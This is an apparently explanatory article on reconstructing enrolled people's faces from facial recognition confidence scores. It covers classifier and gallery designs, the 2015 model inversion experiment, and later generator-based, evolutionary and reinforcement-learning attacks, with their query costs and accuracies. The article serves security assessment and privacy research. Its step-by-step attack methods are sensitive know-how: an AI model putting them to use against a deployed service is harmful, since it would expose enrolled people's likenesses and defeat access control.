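# Reconstructing enrolled faces from the confidence scores of facial recognition systems

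## What a facial recognition service stores and what it returns

A facial recognition service is software that identifies a person from a picture of their face. Suppose a camera at an office entrance photographs someone walking in and sends the image to the service, which returns "Ana, 99". Ana is an enrolled person, meaning someone whose face the operator has set the system up to recognise, and 99 is a confidence score. *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, published by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the same exchange and adds that designers of these systems often let third parties send queries.

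The score helps whoever runs the door decide whether to trust the name. Its value depends on both the submitted picture and what the system stores about Ana, so a person who submits many pictures and keeps the scores has many measurements of the same hidden data. Researchers have studied how to turn such measurements back into an image of the enrolled person since at least 2015, when *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, described rebuilding faces from a model's confidence values. How much a service reveals depends first on what it stores about Ana, and there are two quite different designs.

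### Classifiers

One way to build the service is to collect photos of every enrolled person, label them with names and train a classifier on them. The classifier is a model that gives the probability that a face belongs to each person on a fixed list. The operator can delete the photos after training. What the model learned about each person remains spread through its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call recognition from a fixed list the closed-set setting. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) explains that everyone the system will be tested on is already in the training set, so recognition amounts to sorting a face into one of the known classes.

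For each image the network first computes one raw output per person, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns these raw outputs into probabilities. If z₁ to zₙ are the raw outputs for n people, the probability for person i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

A system with three enrolled people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, might produce raw outputs of 9, 4 and 3 for an image. The exponentials of these outputs are about 8,103, 55 and 20, which add up to 8,178. Dividing each by that total gives Ana 99.1%, Ben 0.7% and Chloe 0.2%.

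The three figures always add up to 100%, whoever is in the picture. They depend only on the gaps between the raw outputs, so outputs of 1, −4 and −5 give exactly the same percentages as 9, 4 and 3. A stranger who looks like nobody on the list, but slightly more like Ana than like the others, can therefore come back as "Ana, 99". This is a serious defect at a real door. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and Rudd, 2017) points out that only a fraction of the faces a working system processes belong to enrolled people, and that the system must be able to reject the rest. A plain softmax classifier has no "none of these" answer unless its designer adds one. It also cannot add a fourth employee without further training, because the list of names is part of the model.

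### Galleries

The other design separates learning about faces in general from storing particular ones. A developer trains a feature extractor once, on a very large collection of photos. The extractor can then turn any face, including faces that weren't in those photos, into a template, which is a list of numbers, often 512 of them. It is trained to produce similar templates for photos of the same person and dissimilar ones for photos of different people. To enrol Ana, the operator runs her badge photo through the extractor and stores the template under her name. The stored templates make up the gallery.

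Amazon's Rekognition service extracts a feature vector from each enrolled face and stores the vector but not the image, according to AWS's *index-faces* reference page. The gallery still contains personal data even without the photos. The ICO warns that some models hold their data by design, including "k-nearest neighbours" models, which answer a query by looking up the most similar stored examples. A gallery search does the same with stored feature vectors.

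When a new face arrives, the extractor computes its template and the system compares it with those in the gallery. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two templates. For templates a and b it is

cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where d is the number of entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means that the templates point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. With templates of only two numbers, a new face at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against Ana at (0.8, 0.6), 0.80 against Ben at (0, 1) and 0 against Chloe at (−0.8, 0.6).

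These scores do not sum to a fixed total. Each depends only on the new face and one stored template, so enrolling a hundred more people would not change Ana's score of 0.96. This matters for leakage because a gallery score directly measures the distance to one person's template, whereas a class probability combines Ana's raw output with everyone else's.

Some systems use distance instead of the cosine. For templates scaled to length 1, the two carry the same information because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system with templates of 128 numbers. In its example of a few pairs of photos with varied light and pose, a squared-distance cut-off of 1.1 correctly separates pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people. That cut-off corresponds to a cosine of 0.45, and the cosine for two photos of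 the same person can be well below 1.

### Training faces and enrolled faces

The people enrolled in a classifier are the ones in its training photos, but a gallery system is usually trained on photos of other people. Schroff and colleagues wanted their system to handle people it had not been trained on, so they trained it on photos of about 8 million people and held back a test set of about a million images in which none of those people appeared.

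The two designs are nonetheless closely related, because an extractor can be trained as a classifier. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained the widely used extractor in *ArcFace* this way, in one case on 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. The classifier's last layer held a list of 512 weights for each person, and training pulled each list towards the centre of that person's templates. Deng and colleagues then discarded that layer and kept the part that produces templates. A company that builds its door system on such an extractor therefore has a model that was first trained to classify other people, plus a gallery of its own staff.

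An assessment of a gallery system therefore involves two groups of people. The extractor was trained on photos of 85,000 people, but the service returns scores only for the enrolled staff, whose photos were not used in training. Model inversion works back from a model's outputs to its training data, so in the strict sense it concerns only the training faces. Reconstructing an enrolled face requires template inversion, which means recovering or approximating a template and then producing a face image from it.

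Training data and enrolled data can overlap. A public figure may be in both a training set gathered from the web and a customer's gallery, and an operator may retrain an extractor on its own staff. Deng and colleagues had to remove people who appeared in both their training and test data. The terms in product manuals are also an unreliable guide to whether a model is being trained. The "Train" operation in Microsoft's face service, for example, only prepares the enrolled data for comparison. A better test of whether enrollment is separate from training is whether the operator can add a person without changing the model.

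### What a score of 99 means

In a classifier, a score of 99 for Ana means that the model gives her 99% of the probability divided among the people on the list. The score only compares Ana with Ben and Chloe, on the assumption that the face belongs to one of the three.

In a gallery system, the vendor calculates the confidence score from a similarity score and chooses the scale, so a displayed 99 need not mean a cosine similarity of 0.99. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence* that commercial services do not publish the formula. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its face service, which scores from 0 to 1, warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces match.

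The ArcFace design allows a direct comparison because its raw outputs are cosines multiplied by a fixed 64. If a face's template has a cosine of 0.30 with Ana's list of weights and 0.20 with each of the other two, multiplication widens the gap from 0.10 to 6.4, and softmax turns that into 99.7% for Ana. A gallery system that stored the same three lists as templates and required a cosine of 0.45 for a match would report no match for this face.

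According to AWS's documentation, *SearchFacesByImage* returns a "Similarity" value and a "Confidence" value for each matching face, both from 0 to 100. The confidence value is the estimated likelihood that the box drawn by the software contains a face. Only the similarity value matters for leakage.

### Thresholds and false matches

A score becomes a decision at the threshold, the value above which the system declares a match. Set it low and strangers get in; set it high and Ana sometimes stands outside in the rain. The standard way to describe a setting is by its false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts:

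FMR(t) = (different-person comparisons that score above t) / (all different-person comparisons)

The US standards institute NIST suggests that a reasonable setting for unlocking a phone might let in a random person once in 10,000 tries. Border control and banking need stricter settings. Kim and colleagues use a rate of one in a million as their benchmark for high security, following NIST's tests of one-to-one comparison.

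Those rates are for a single comparison, and a search of a gallery makes many. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of n enrolled people is

1 − (1 − FMR)ⁿ

which is roughly n times the FMR while that product stays small. NIST (2022) uses a version of this formula that allows for different rates between demographic groups, and cautions that not every algorithm follows it. With 10,000 people enrolled, an FMR of one in a million gives a stranger about a 1% chance of matching somebody. At the phone setting the chance would be 63%.

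NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)* defines the rate using "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own face without trying to imitate anyone. A low FMR therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an image built to score well. The threshold still determines how close such an image must come, but an FMR of one in a million doesn't mean that an attacker's chance of success is one in a million.

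### Levels of access

An outsider's options also depend on how much of the system they can access. With query-only access (often called black-box), they can submit images and read the results but can't inspect the model. Full model access (white-box) means having the model itself, for instance because the vendor ships it to run on the customer's own machines. Someone with the model can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Someone with only query access has to work this out by trial and error.

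Depending on the service, an attacker with query-only access may receive only a name, a name with a score, scores for several people, or even the template of the submitted face. Kim and colleagues classify attacks that use templates separately from attacks that use only scores. Many services also return nothing for a face that scores below the threshold, so the attacker can't see low scores.

In a gallery system, the model and the gallery are separate, so access to one doesn't include access to the other. Anyone can download the trained extractors that Deng and colleagues published, but they reveal nothing about who is enrolled at a given office. A thief who copies the gallery has the templates without sending any queries. Someone who downloads a classifier, by contrast, has everything that training retained of Ana.

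### A photo, a likeness or an impersonation

Reports that someone has "reconstructed a face" can refer to any of three results.

The most literal form of reconstruction is recovering an actual training photo, including its background and the person's haircut that day. A classifier has been trained on such photos, but a gallery system's extractor normally has not been trained on the enrolled ones. A template is also a poor record of any single photo, because the extractor is trained to give the same output for the same person whatever the light and pose.

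A likeness is a reconstruction in which a human can recognise the enrolled person. It doesn't have to match any real photo. The 2015 experiment used this standard, counting a reconstruction as a success if people could use it to pick the right person out of a set of faces. A likeness may be enough to harm privacy, because someone who had only Ana's name now knows what she looks like.

An impersonation image is one that the system accepts as the enrolled person, whether or not a human would. Software can classify images very differently from people, as with the images of turtles, mentioned by the ICO, that a model classified as guns. An image may clear the threshold for Ana and look like someone else, or hardly like a face. It then harms whatever the system guards, but may not reveal what Ana looks like. A drawing that her colleagues would recognize at once may also score too low to open the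 door.

The same distinctions apply to claims of safety. Microsoft states in its definition of a facial template that "the original images cannot be reconstructed" from one. Read literally, this rules out recovering the enrolment photo, but it leaves open whether a template can yield a likeness of Ana or an image that passes for her at the door.

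## Rebuilding a face from class probabilities: the 2015 experiment

Model inversion began in medicine. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a model that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin from genes and medical background. They used the model in reverse to predict a patient's genetic markers from background and dose. Their predictions were up to 22 percentage points more accurate than guesses based on how common each variant is.

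Their method tried every possible value of the unknown marker. That is easy for a gene with three variants but impractical for a face, because even a small grey portrait of 92 by 112 pixels has 10,304 unknown values. For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues therefore used a search guided by the confidence score. They assumed an attacker who knows an enrolled person's name and can use the classifier, but has none of the training photos.

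### Climbing towards a higher score

Suppose the attacker wants Ana's face. Write f(x) for the probability of Ana that the classifier returns for an image x. The attack defines a cost, which is small when that probability is large:

c(x) = 1 − f(x)

An image that the classifier rates as 3% Ana has a cost of 0.97, and one rated 99% Ana has a cost of 0.01. The attacker looks for an image with the lowest cost.

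The search starts from a blank image in which every pixel is zero. At each step the attacker's software computes the gradient of the cost, which has one number for each of the 10,304 pixels. The software then changes all the pixels at once, each in the direction that lowers the cost:

next image = clean(x − λ∇c(x))

Here ∇c(x) is the gradient and λ is the step size, which Fredrikson and colleagues set to 0.1. The function "clean" is any image processing the attacker chooses to apply between steps, such as removing noise. Fredrikson and colleagues left it out for two of their three models.

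The search runs for at most 5,000 steps. It stops earlier if the newest cost is no better than the worst of the previous 100, or if the cost reaches a preset target. The attacker keeps the image with the lowest cost. The published target is a cost of 0.99, which, read literally, would stop the search once Ana's probability reached 1%. A classifier that divides its probability evenly among 40 people already gives her 2.5%, so Fredrikson and colleagues probably meant a probability of 99%.

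The full cost function can also include a term for what the attacker already knows. The researchers used this term in a second attack, which starts from a photo too blurred for the model to classify correctly and tries to sharpen it until someone can identify the person. For reconstruction from a name alone, they set the term to zero. That procedure has no built-in description of a face, such as a rule that eyes come in pairs or that skin is smooth, so any resemblance to a face in the result has to come from the model.

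### Three classifiers for forty people

The photos came from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge's *The Database of Faces* (2002), a collection of ten greyscale portraits of each of 40 people. The lab took them between April 1992 and April 1994, with some variation in lighting, expression and whether the person wore glasses. Everyone sat upright and faced the camera in front of a plain dark background. Fredrikson and colleagues used seven photos of each person for training (280 in total) and three for validation (120 in total).

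The experiment used three classifiers of increasing complexity. Softmax regression connects the pixels directly to the 40 raw outputs. The multilayer perceptron adds a hidden layer of 3,000 units between them. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the pixels and passes on a squashed version of it. The stacked denoising autoencoder has two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units. Training makes each layer compress its input into a form from which the network can rebuild it.

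| Model | Hidden layers | Error rate | Average steps per face | Average time per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | none | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | one | 4.2% | 3,096 | 21.6 minutes |
| Denoising autoencoder | two | 3.3% | 4,729 | 11.5 minutes |

The error rates correspond to nine, five and four mistakes on 120 validation photos, so the models' accuracy ranking depends on a few photos. The times are for an attacker with full access to the model and an eight-core machine. The autoencoder searches averaged close to the limit of 5,000 steps, which suggests that many of them reached it before converging.

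The autoencoder also needed a modified attack. Fredrikson and colleagues searched over the 1,000 numbers in its first hidden layer instead of the pixels. After each step they used the network to turn those numbers back into an image, removed noise from it, sharpened it and compressed it back into 1,000 numbers. This removed much of the speckle and brought the shades closer to those of the training photos. The attack took more steps on the autoencoder than on the perceptron but less time, because each step had fewer numbers to adjust. The modified attack requires full access to the model, because the attacker has to run the network's inner layers separately.

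Even with the extra processing, the autoencoder produced the blurriest faces. The perceptron gave a faint outline of the person's features. Softmax regression, the least accurate of the three classifiers, gave sharp, recognisable faces.

### Why the simplest model gave the sharpest faces

Fredrikson and colleagues reported this ranking without deriving it, but for softmax regression the algebra is short. The model keeps one weight per pixel for each enrolled person. Ana's raw output for an image is

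z = w · x + b

where w is her list of 10,304 weights, w · x is the sum of each weight times the matching pixel, and b is a single adjustable number. Because there is one weight for every pixel, her weights can be displayed as a picture of the same size as the photos.

The attack needs to know how Ana's probability p changes with the image. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

∇p = p × (w − w̄)

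where w̄ is the average of all 40 people's weights, with each person's weights counted in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives them. Each step of the attack therefore adds to the image a multiple of Ana's weight picture, minus a blend of everyone's. An attack that starts from a blank image can never produce anything except a mixture of the 40 weight pictures.

What those pictures contain depends on training. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh give the rule: for each training photo, the procedure moves each person's weights in the direction of that photo, by an amount that depends on the gap between the right answer and the model's prediction. For Ana's weights the change is

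change in w = η × (y − p) × photo

where η is a small learning rate and y is 1 if the photo shows Ana and 0 if it shows someone else. Since p always lies between 0 and 1, y − p is positive for every photo of Ana and negative for every photo of anyone else. If the weights start at zero, then however long training lasts, Ana's weights are a sum of her own photos with positive factors and other people's photos with negative ones.

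An example with three-pixel photos shows the effect. Ana's photo is (0.9, 0.3, 0.5), Ben's is (0.3, 0.9, 0.5) and Chloe's is (0.3, 0.3, 0.5). Before training, the model assigns each person a probability of one third. With a learning rate of 1, the first pass over the photos sets Ana's weights to two thirds of her own photo minus a third of each of the others, or (0.4, −0.2, 0). The first pixel is light because Ana is brighter there than the other two. The second is dark because Ben is bright there and she is not. The third is zero because it is the same in all three photos, as a shared background would be.

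With 40 people and seven photos each, the same calculation gives each of Ana's photos a factor of 39/40 and each of the other 273 photos a factor of −1/40. The total is about 6.8 times the difference between the average of her photos and the average of the others. Later passes change the factors, giving more influence to photos that the model still gets wrong, but they add nothing that was not already in the photos.

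In the three-pixel model, the attack starts from a blank image, which gives all three people the same probability. The three sets of weights add up to zero, so w̄ is zero, and the first step produces a faint copy of the target's weights, (0.4, −0.2, 0). For softmax regression, the attack therefore does little more than recover an image that training had already stored in the weights, which is consistent with the average of only 5.6 steps per face.

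The derivation depends on the weights starting at zero, but Fredrikson and colleagues did not report their starting values. They trained with the software library pylearn2. In *pylearn2 tutorial*, Goodfellow sets all the starting weights of a softmax regression to zero and notes that this is safe for this type of model. Small random starting weights would change the result only slightly. Training only adds combinations of the photos to the weights, so most of the initial randomness would remain as noise over the same picture.

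In the perceptron, the weights attached to the pixels belong to 3,000 hidden units that all 40 people share, and Ana's own weights apply only to the outputs of those units. The gradient is therefore a mixture of 3,000 patterns, none of which is a picture of her. The hidden units' weights also can't all start at zero, because the units would then all learn the same thing, so the weights start out random, and that noise remains after training. This is probably why the perceptron gave only faint outlines after thousands of steps.

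The softmax result is at most a likeness of Ana, since it blends seven photos of her and can't reproduce any one of them. It is also close to an average. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that the blurry inversions in its own comparison are only averages, and *Measuring whether a reconstruction succeeded* discusses this objection to such images.

### Testing the faces on people

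To test whether people could recognise the reconstructions, Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack on all 40 names for each model and hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers saw a reconstructed face next to five photos from the database and had to choose the photo of the same person or answer that the person was not present.

The right person was among the five photos in 80% of the trials. The photo of that person came from the validation set, so a worker couldn't succeed by matching a reconstruction to a picture the model had been trained on. In 10% of the trials, the workers saw an ordinary photo instead of a reconstruction, to measure how well they matched faces in general. Each batch of trials ran three times with the same images. The workers earned 8 cents per task, plus 5 cents for a correct answer, and usually took less than 40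 seconds.

For softmax regression the results were as follows.

- **75% overall.** This is the share of all answers that were correct, including correct answers of "not present".
- **Up to 87% identification.** This counts only the trials in which the right person was among the five photos, and gives the share in which workers picked that person.
- **About 95% for skilled workers.** Fredrikson and colleagues defined these as workers who had completed at least five of the tasks with at least 75% accuracy.

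The 75% average for softmax regression is the fairest summary of what an ordinary viewer could do. Random guessing among the six possible answers would be right about 17% of the time (the paper gives this as just under 20%), and accuracy for all three models was at least twice that. The paper's introduction puts the softmax average above 80%, but the results section gives 75%.

The 87% is higher because it leaves out the trials in which the right answer was "not present". If both figures were counted the same way, workers did worse when the person was missing, so they tended to pick somebody anyway. A witness who is shown a reconstruction by an attacker may likewise name the nearest match even if it is wrong.

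The 95% figure is harder to interpret because Fredrikson and colleagues chose the skilled workers by their accuracy. Leaving out everyone who scored below 75% raises the average, even if some of those who remain were only lucky over five tasks. The figure suggests that the reconstructions contain enough detail for an attentive person to use, but it doesn't predict how well a new viewer would do.

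All these figures measure how well people can pick a face out of a small line-up. The wrong photos were of people chosen at random from the database, so a beard or hairline could often be enough to pick the right one. Naming a stranger from the reconstruction, or finding them in a crowd, would be much harder. But picking a face from a small group is a realistic threat in an office of 40 people, where an outsider with a staff list could compare the reconstruction with the faces coming through the door.

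### Working from queries alone

All the run times so far assume full model access. With query-only access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, submits the image and notes how much the score moves. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel gives the slope for that pixel:

slope at one pixel ≈ (cost with the pixel slightly brighter − cost with it slightly darker) / (difference in brightness)

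Estimating the gradient once takes two calls per pixel, or about 20,600 calls in total. The attacker has to estimate it again after each step, because the gradient is different at the new image.

Fredrikson and colleagues tried this with a standard numerical routine in place of the exact gradient. For softmax regression, the faces looked identical to those reconstructed with full access to the model, and a run took about a minute on average. The attack was therefore possible without seeing the model. However, they had trained the classifier themselves, and it returned scores at full 64-bit precision. The precision matters because rounding the scores defeated the attack in a test described in *Limiting what the answers reveal*.

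For the deeper models they calculated the cost at 70 milliseconds per call, their estimate of the delay:

20,608 calls × 0.07 seconds ≈ 24 minutes per step

The perceptron needed 3,096 steps on average, or about 52 days and 64 million calls for one face. The autoencoder needed 4,729 steps, or about 79 days and 97 million calls. These times match the 50 to 80 days Fredrikson and colleagues gave. Most of the services they looked at charged by the query.

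The autoencoder figure is the less reliable of the two. It combines the step count from a search over 1,000 inner numbers, which a query-only attacker can't carry out, with a per-step estimate for a search over 10,304 pixels. The experiment doesn't show how many steps a search over pixels would have needed, or whether it would have produced a face.

With the same delay, softmax regression would also take longer than a minute. At 5.6 steps, one face would take about 115,000 queries and a little over two hours. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) gives a much lower figure for the same model, about 20,600 queries and 24 minutes, which is exactly what one step would take. One step may be enough, since the first step from a blank image already produces a faint copy of the person's weight picture. The estimate for all 40 faces is about 800,000 queries and 16 hours.

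That follow-up study also found that it was more efficient to copy the model first. Each answer from the classifier gives an equation that links a known image to the unknown weights, and enough of these equations determine the weights closely. The researchers obtained a close copy of the softmax model, which has 412,160 weights, using 41,216 queries and ten hours of computing. The queries would take less than an hour to send. They then ran the full-access attack on the copy and recovered all 40 faces, which looked the same as those recovered from the original model.

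This blurs the line between query-only and full model access. An operator who keeps a small model on its own server but returns every probability to many decimal places may be revealing enough for an attacker to copy the model. The queries needn't depend on earlier answers, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

Larger models take more queries to copy. In the 2016 study's tests on networks with hidden layers, the largest network copied had 2,225 parameters, and the best match took about five queries per parameter. The 2015 perceptron had about 31 million parameters. Even at one query per parameter, copying it would take about 31 million queries, half as many as reconstructing a single face directly, though the copy could then be used to reconstruct all 40 faces.

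An attacker can also save queries by adjusting fewer numbers, because the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient grows with the number of values being adjusted. If 100 settings were enough to describe a face, each step would take about 200 queries instead of 20,600. Later work takes this approach, including *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), which searches over eigenfaces, standard patterns that add up to a face. The figure of 50 to 80 days applies to one particular method, so an assessor shouldn't treat it as a lower limit for deep models.

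### How far forty laboratory portraits can be generalised

The photos suited the attack unusually well. A sum of photos looks like a face only if the eyes and mouth fall on roughly the same pixels in each, as they do when everyone sits upright and looks straight ahead. Photos from a door camera, with heads turned and at different distances, would blur together. The shared dark background also helped, because it largely cancels out when the training procedure subtracts other people's photos from Ana's.

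The experiment also included only 40 people, so Ana's weights had to separate her from just 39 others. It does not show how recognisable the faces would be with thousands of people enrolled. No one would choose the model that leaked most, softmax regression on raw pixels, to control a real door, because it got one validation photo in 13 wrong even with so few people and in ideal conditions.

Later researchers have judged the results harshly. Le and Carlsson (2023), in *IdDecoder*, write that reconstructions of this kind are usually blurred and that people typically can't recognise the person in them. Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, accepts that the attacks worked on simple models such as logistic regression, but considers the earlier results on neural networks, even simple ones, unconvincing. Jia's view fits the 2015 evidence better, because workers matched the softmax faces to the right people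 most of the time, while the perceptron and the autoencoder gave poor images even to an attacker with full access.

Le and Carlsson's other objection matters more for systems in use today. Most leading systems now compare templates and have no class probabilities for the 2015 attack to increase, so it doesn't apply to them as it stands. It may still apply to a classifier that identifies people from a fixed list of staff, because the experiment showed that class probabilities alone can be enough to produce a likeness of an enrolled person, at least when the model is simple and the scores are precise.

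## Searching among realistic faces instead of pixels

The 2015 attack worked best on softmax regression, whose weights already contained a picture of each person. On a deep classifier, a search over pixels can end in noise that the classifier still identifies as Ana. Since 2020, researchers have largely avoided this by searching only among images that look like faces.

### Why noise can score 99

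A face classifier is trained only on photos of faces. It learns which features distinguish the enrolled people from one another, but not how to tell a face from anything else, so its scores for non-face images are close to arbitrary. These images also far outnumber images of faces. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 adjustable values, and almost every combination looks like static. A search that follows only the score does not favour faces over high-scoring static.

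In *MIRROR*, An, Tao and colleagues (2022) tested a pixel search called DeepInversion, which needs full access to the model. It adjusts an image to raise the classifier's score and to make the activity in the classifier's inner layers match averages recorded during training. With the default settings, the results looked like random noise. After tuning, they contained facial features, but also overlapping faces and misplaced eyes. An and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns which features go with which person without necessarily learning where they belong on a face. The target models gave nearly 100% confidence to most of the images from full-access attacks, however good or bad they looked. A pixel search can therefore produce an image that works for impersonation but doesn't look like the person.

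### Searching the inputs of a generator

The remedy is a generator, a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a picture of a face. Developers usually train one as half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator produces images, a second network called the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photos, and both improve through this competition. An attacker can train a GAN on public photos or download a finished one, and the training photos don't have to include Ana.

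Write z for the list of numbers and G(z) for the face it produces. The attack looks for the z that minimises

L(z) = L_id(z) + λ L_prior(z)

The identity loss, L_id, measures how far the classifier is from recognising the face as Ana. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to Ana for the image G(z). It is about 3.5 when p is 3% and 0.01 when p is 99%. The prior loss, L_prior, is meant to be large when the face is unrealistic, and λ sets the weight of this term. An attacker with full access to the model can compute a gradient through both networks, from the score back to the pixels and from the pixels back to z. In early attacks, z had about 100 numbers to search, while StyleGAN, a later and more capable type of generator, takes 512.

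The attack that introduced this approach, GMI, took its prior loss from the discriminator. In the form An and colleagues give, the loss is

L_prior(z) = log(1 − D(G(z)))

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is a real photo. The closer D gets to 1, the lower the loss. In practice the term did little. When An and colleagues removed it or gave it more weight, the results hardly changed, and some blurry reconstructions had a lower loss than real photos. Their explanation is that by the end of training, the discriminator has only fine details left to learn and no longer judges whether an image looks natural overall.

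StyleGAN first converts z into a second list of numbers that control the style of the face, from its overall shape down to fine detail. An and colleagues searched this second list and replaced the penalty with a limit, keeping each number, measured just before the conversion's last step, within one standard deviation of its average over many random faces. Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024), in *Breaking the Black-Box*, found that a query-only search of the style numbers without any limit again produced images that the target classifier scored highly and a second classifier did not. They searched z instead, because the generator always converts it into a plausible style.

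A generator also makes the results harder to judge by eye. Its output will look like a real person whether or not it looks like Ana, because it learned skin, hair and lighting from photos of strangers. An and colleagues therefore compared their attack, MIRROR, with simply picking the generator's training photo that the classifier scored highest for the target. This simple method beat the earlier published attacks in most cases. When 120 people compared its results with MIRROR's, they preferred the MIRROR image about 69% of the time and the stranger's photo the rest of the time.

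### Attacks with full model access

*The Secret Revealer* introduced GMI in 2020, with images of 64 by 64 pixels. A year later, KED-MI used the target classifier to help train the GAN, whose discriminator learned to predict the classifier's outputs as well as detect fakes. It also recovered a range of possible faces for each person instead of one. Plug and Play (2022) used an existing StyleGAN trained independently of the target, so the attack depended less on finding public photos similar to the private ones.

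Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, compared several of these methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. They trained target classifiers on 30,027 photos of 1,000 people and the generator on 30,000 photos of other people from the same dataset. They measured attack accuracy as the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, trained on the same photos as the targets, assigned to the right person. GMI reached 19–30%, depending on the target classifier, and KED-MI reached 70–77%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

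All the attack accuracies below come from tests of this kind, in which another network evaluates the reconstructions. Such figures can be too high, as *Measuring whether a reconstruction succeeded* explains.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning

With query-only access, the attacker can still run the generator but can't compute a gradient through the classifier. The simplest substitute is to try many faces and combine the best ones, as the query-only version of MIRROR does. It submits a pool of generated faces and keeps those that score highest for Ana. To make a new face, it picks two parents from these faces, favouring high scorers, and takes each style number from one parent or the other. If the parents score 0.6 and 0.2, each number has a 75% chance of coming from the first. It then adds small random changes, applies the limit described above and submits the new faces. It always keeps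 the best face so far for the next round.

Evolution uses only Ana's own score from each answer. Han and colleagues measured its attack accuracy at 41–57% on CelebA. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it needs 100,000 queries for the initial pool, which the attacker can reuse for every target, plus 20,000 for each person.

An and colleagues also tried the method on Microsoft's Azure face service, where they enrolled eight people from a research dataset. The service accepted all eight reconstructions as the right people, but a separate recognition model ranked the right person first for only three of them. They got the same two results with a model trained on the commercial platform Clarifai. The images worked for impersonation every time, but the small sample and the separate model's results give much less evidence that they looked like the enrolled people.

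Han and colleagues used the scores as rewards in their own method, RLB-MI. They trained a small network, the agent, to take a random z and propose a better one. Its reward is

R = 2r₁ + 2r₂ + 8r₃

where r₁ is the logarithm of Ana's probability for the updated face, r₂ is the same for the face the agent proposed, and r₃ is the logarithm of Ana's lead over the next most likely person. (A small floor prevents r₃ from being undefined when she isn't in the lead.) In the main experiments the update went all the way to the proposal, so r₁ and r₂ were equal. A face scored 60% Ana and 30% Ben then earns about −11.7, and one scored 95% Ana and 2% Ben earns about −0.8. The heavy weight on r₃ pushes the agent towards whatever distinguishes Ana from the people most like her.

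On CelebA, RLB-MI reached 66–80% accuracy. It did better than KED-MI, which had full access to the model, on two of the three networks. Its accuracy was lower on two smaller datasets of public figures, at 47.5% on FaceScrub (200 people) and 42% on PubFig83 (50 people). On PubFig83, accuracy peaked after about 25,000 rounds and then declined with further queries, which Han and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

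The agent trains for 40,000 rounds per person. Li and colleagues count this as 80,000 queries, while *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts nearly 120,000. The difference probably comes from how each counts the three parts of the reward. The published procedure scores two images per round, and the third part can reuse the first image's scores. Since the two images were identical in the main experiments, 40,000 different queries would have been enough. Assessors comparing published query counts should allow for differences of this size.

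Later variants kept the same reward but changed the learning method. *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used two agents to find a range of suitable faces, with one adjusting the range's average and the other its spread. *PPO-MI* (2025) used a different learning algorithm to try to reduce the number of queries.

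### Learning to turn scores into faces

Evolution and reinforcement learning both start a new search for each person. An alternative is to train a network that inverts the classifier, taking a list of scores and returning a face. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) used a simple network for this in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, but it performed poorly on deep classifiers. Its accuracy was 4–11% in Han and colleagues' tests on CelebA.

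Liu, Zhang and colleagues improved the idea with a method called P2I. They submit public photos to the classifier and, for each enrolled person, keep the ones with the highest scores. They then train an encoder to convert each photo's scores into StyleGAN style numbers that reproduce the photo. Part of the training signal comes from ArcFace, a public face recognition model, which checks that the rebuilt face and the original show the same person. Without that check, attack accuracy in one test fell from 49% to 3%.

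To reconstruct Ana's face, P2I takes the strangers whom the classifier scored highest for Ana. It raises her score a little in each stranger's list, converts each list into style numbers with the finished encoder, and averages the results, giving more weight to the higher scorers. It blends several strangers because one may share her jaw and another her eyes. The more obvious method, entering a score of 100% for Ana and zero for everyone else, had an accuracy of only 0–2% on the three datasets tested.

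On CelebA, P2I reached 72–87%. The abstract's 8.5% improvement over RLB-MI is relative, and the gain on the network it refers to is 5.6 percentage points. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that P2I used 130,000 queries for 300 people, compared with 36 million for RLB-MI. P2I uses its queries to score images for training the encoder, so attacking one person would probably take nearly as many as attacking all 300. It also needs the full list of scores, which is the encoder's input.

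### Starting from a rough copy

SMILE, the method in *From Head to Tail*, needs the fewest queries for a single target. Li and colleagues combined a generator with an idea from the 2016 work on softmax regression, which was to copy the model first and then attack the copy. SMILE's copy can be rough because it only has to provide a good starting point.

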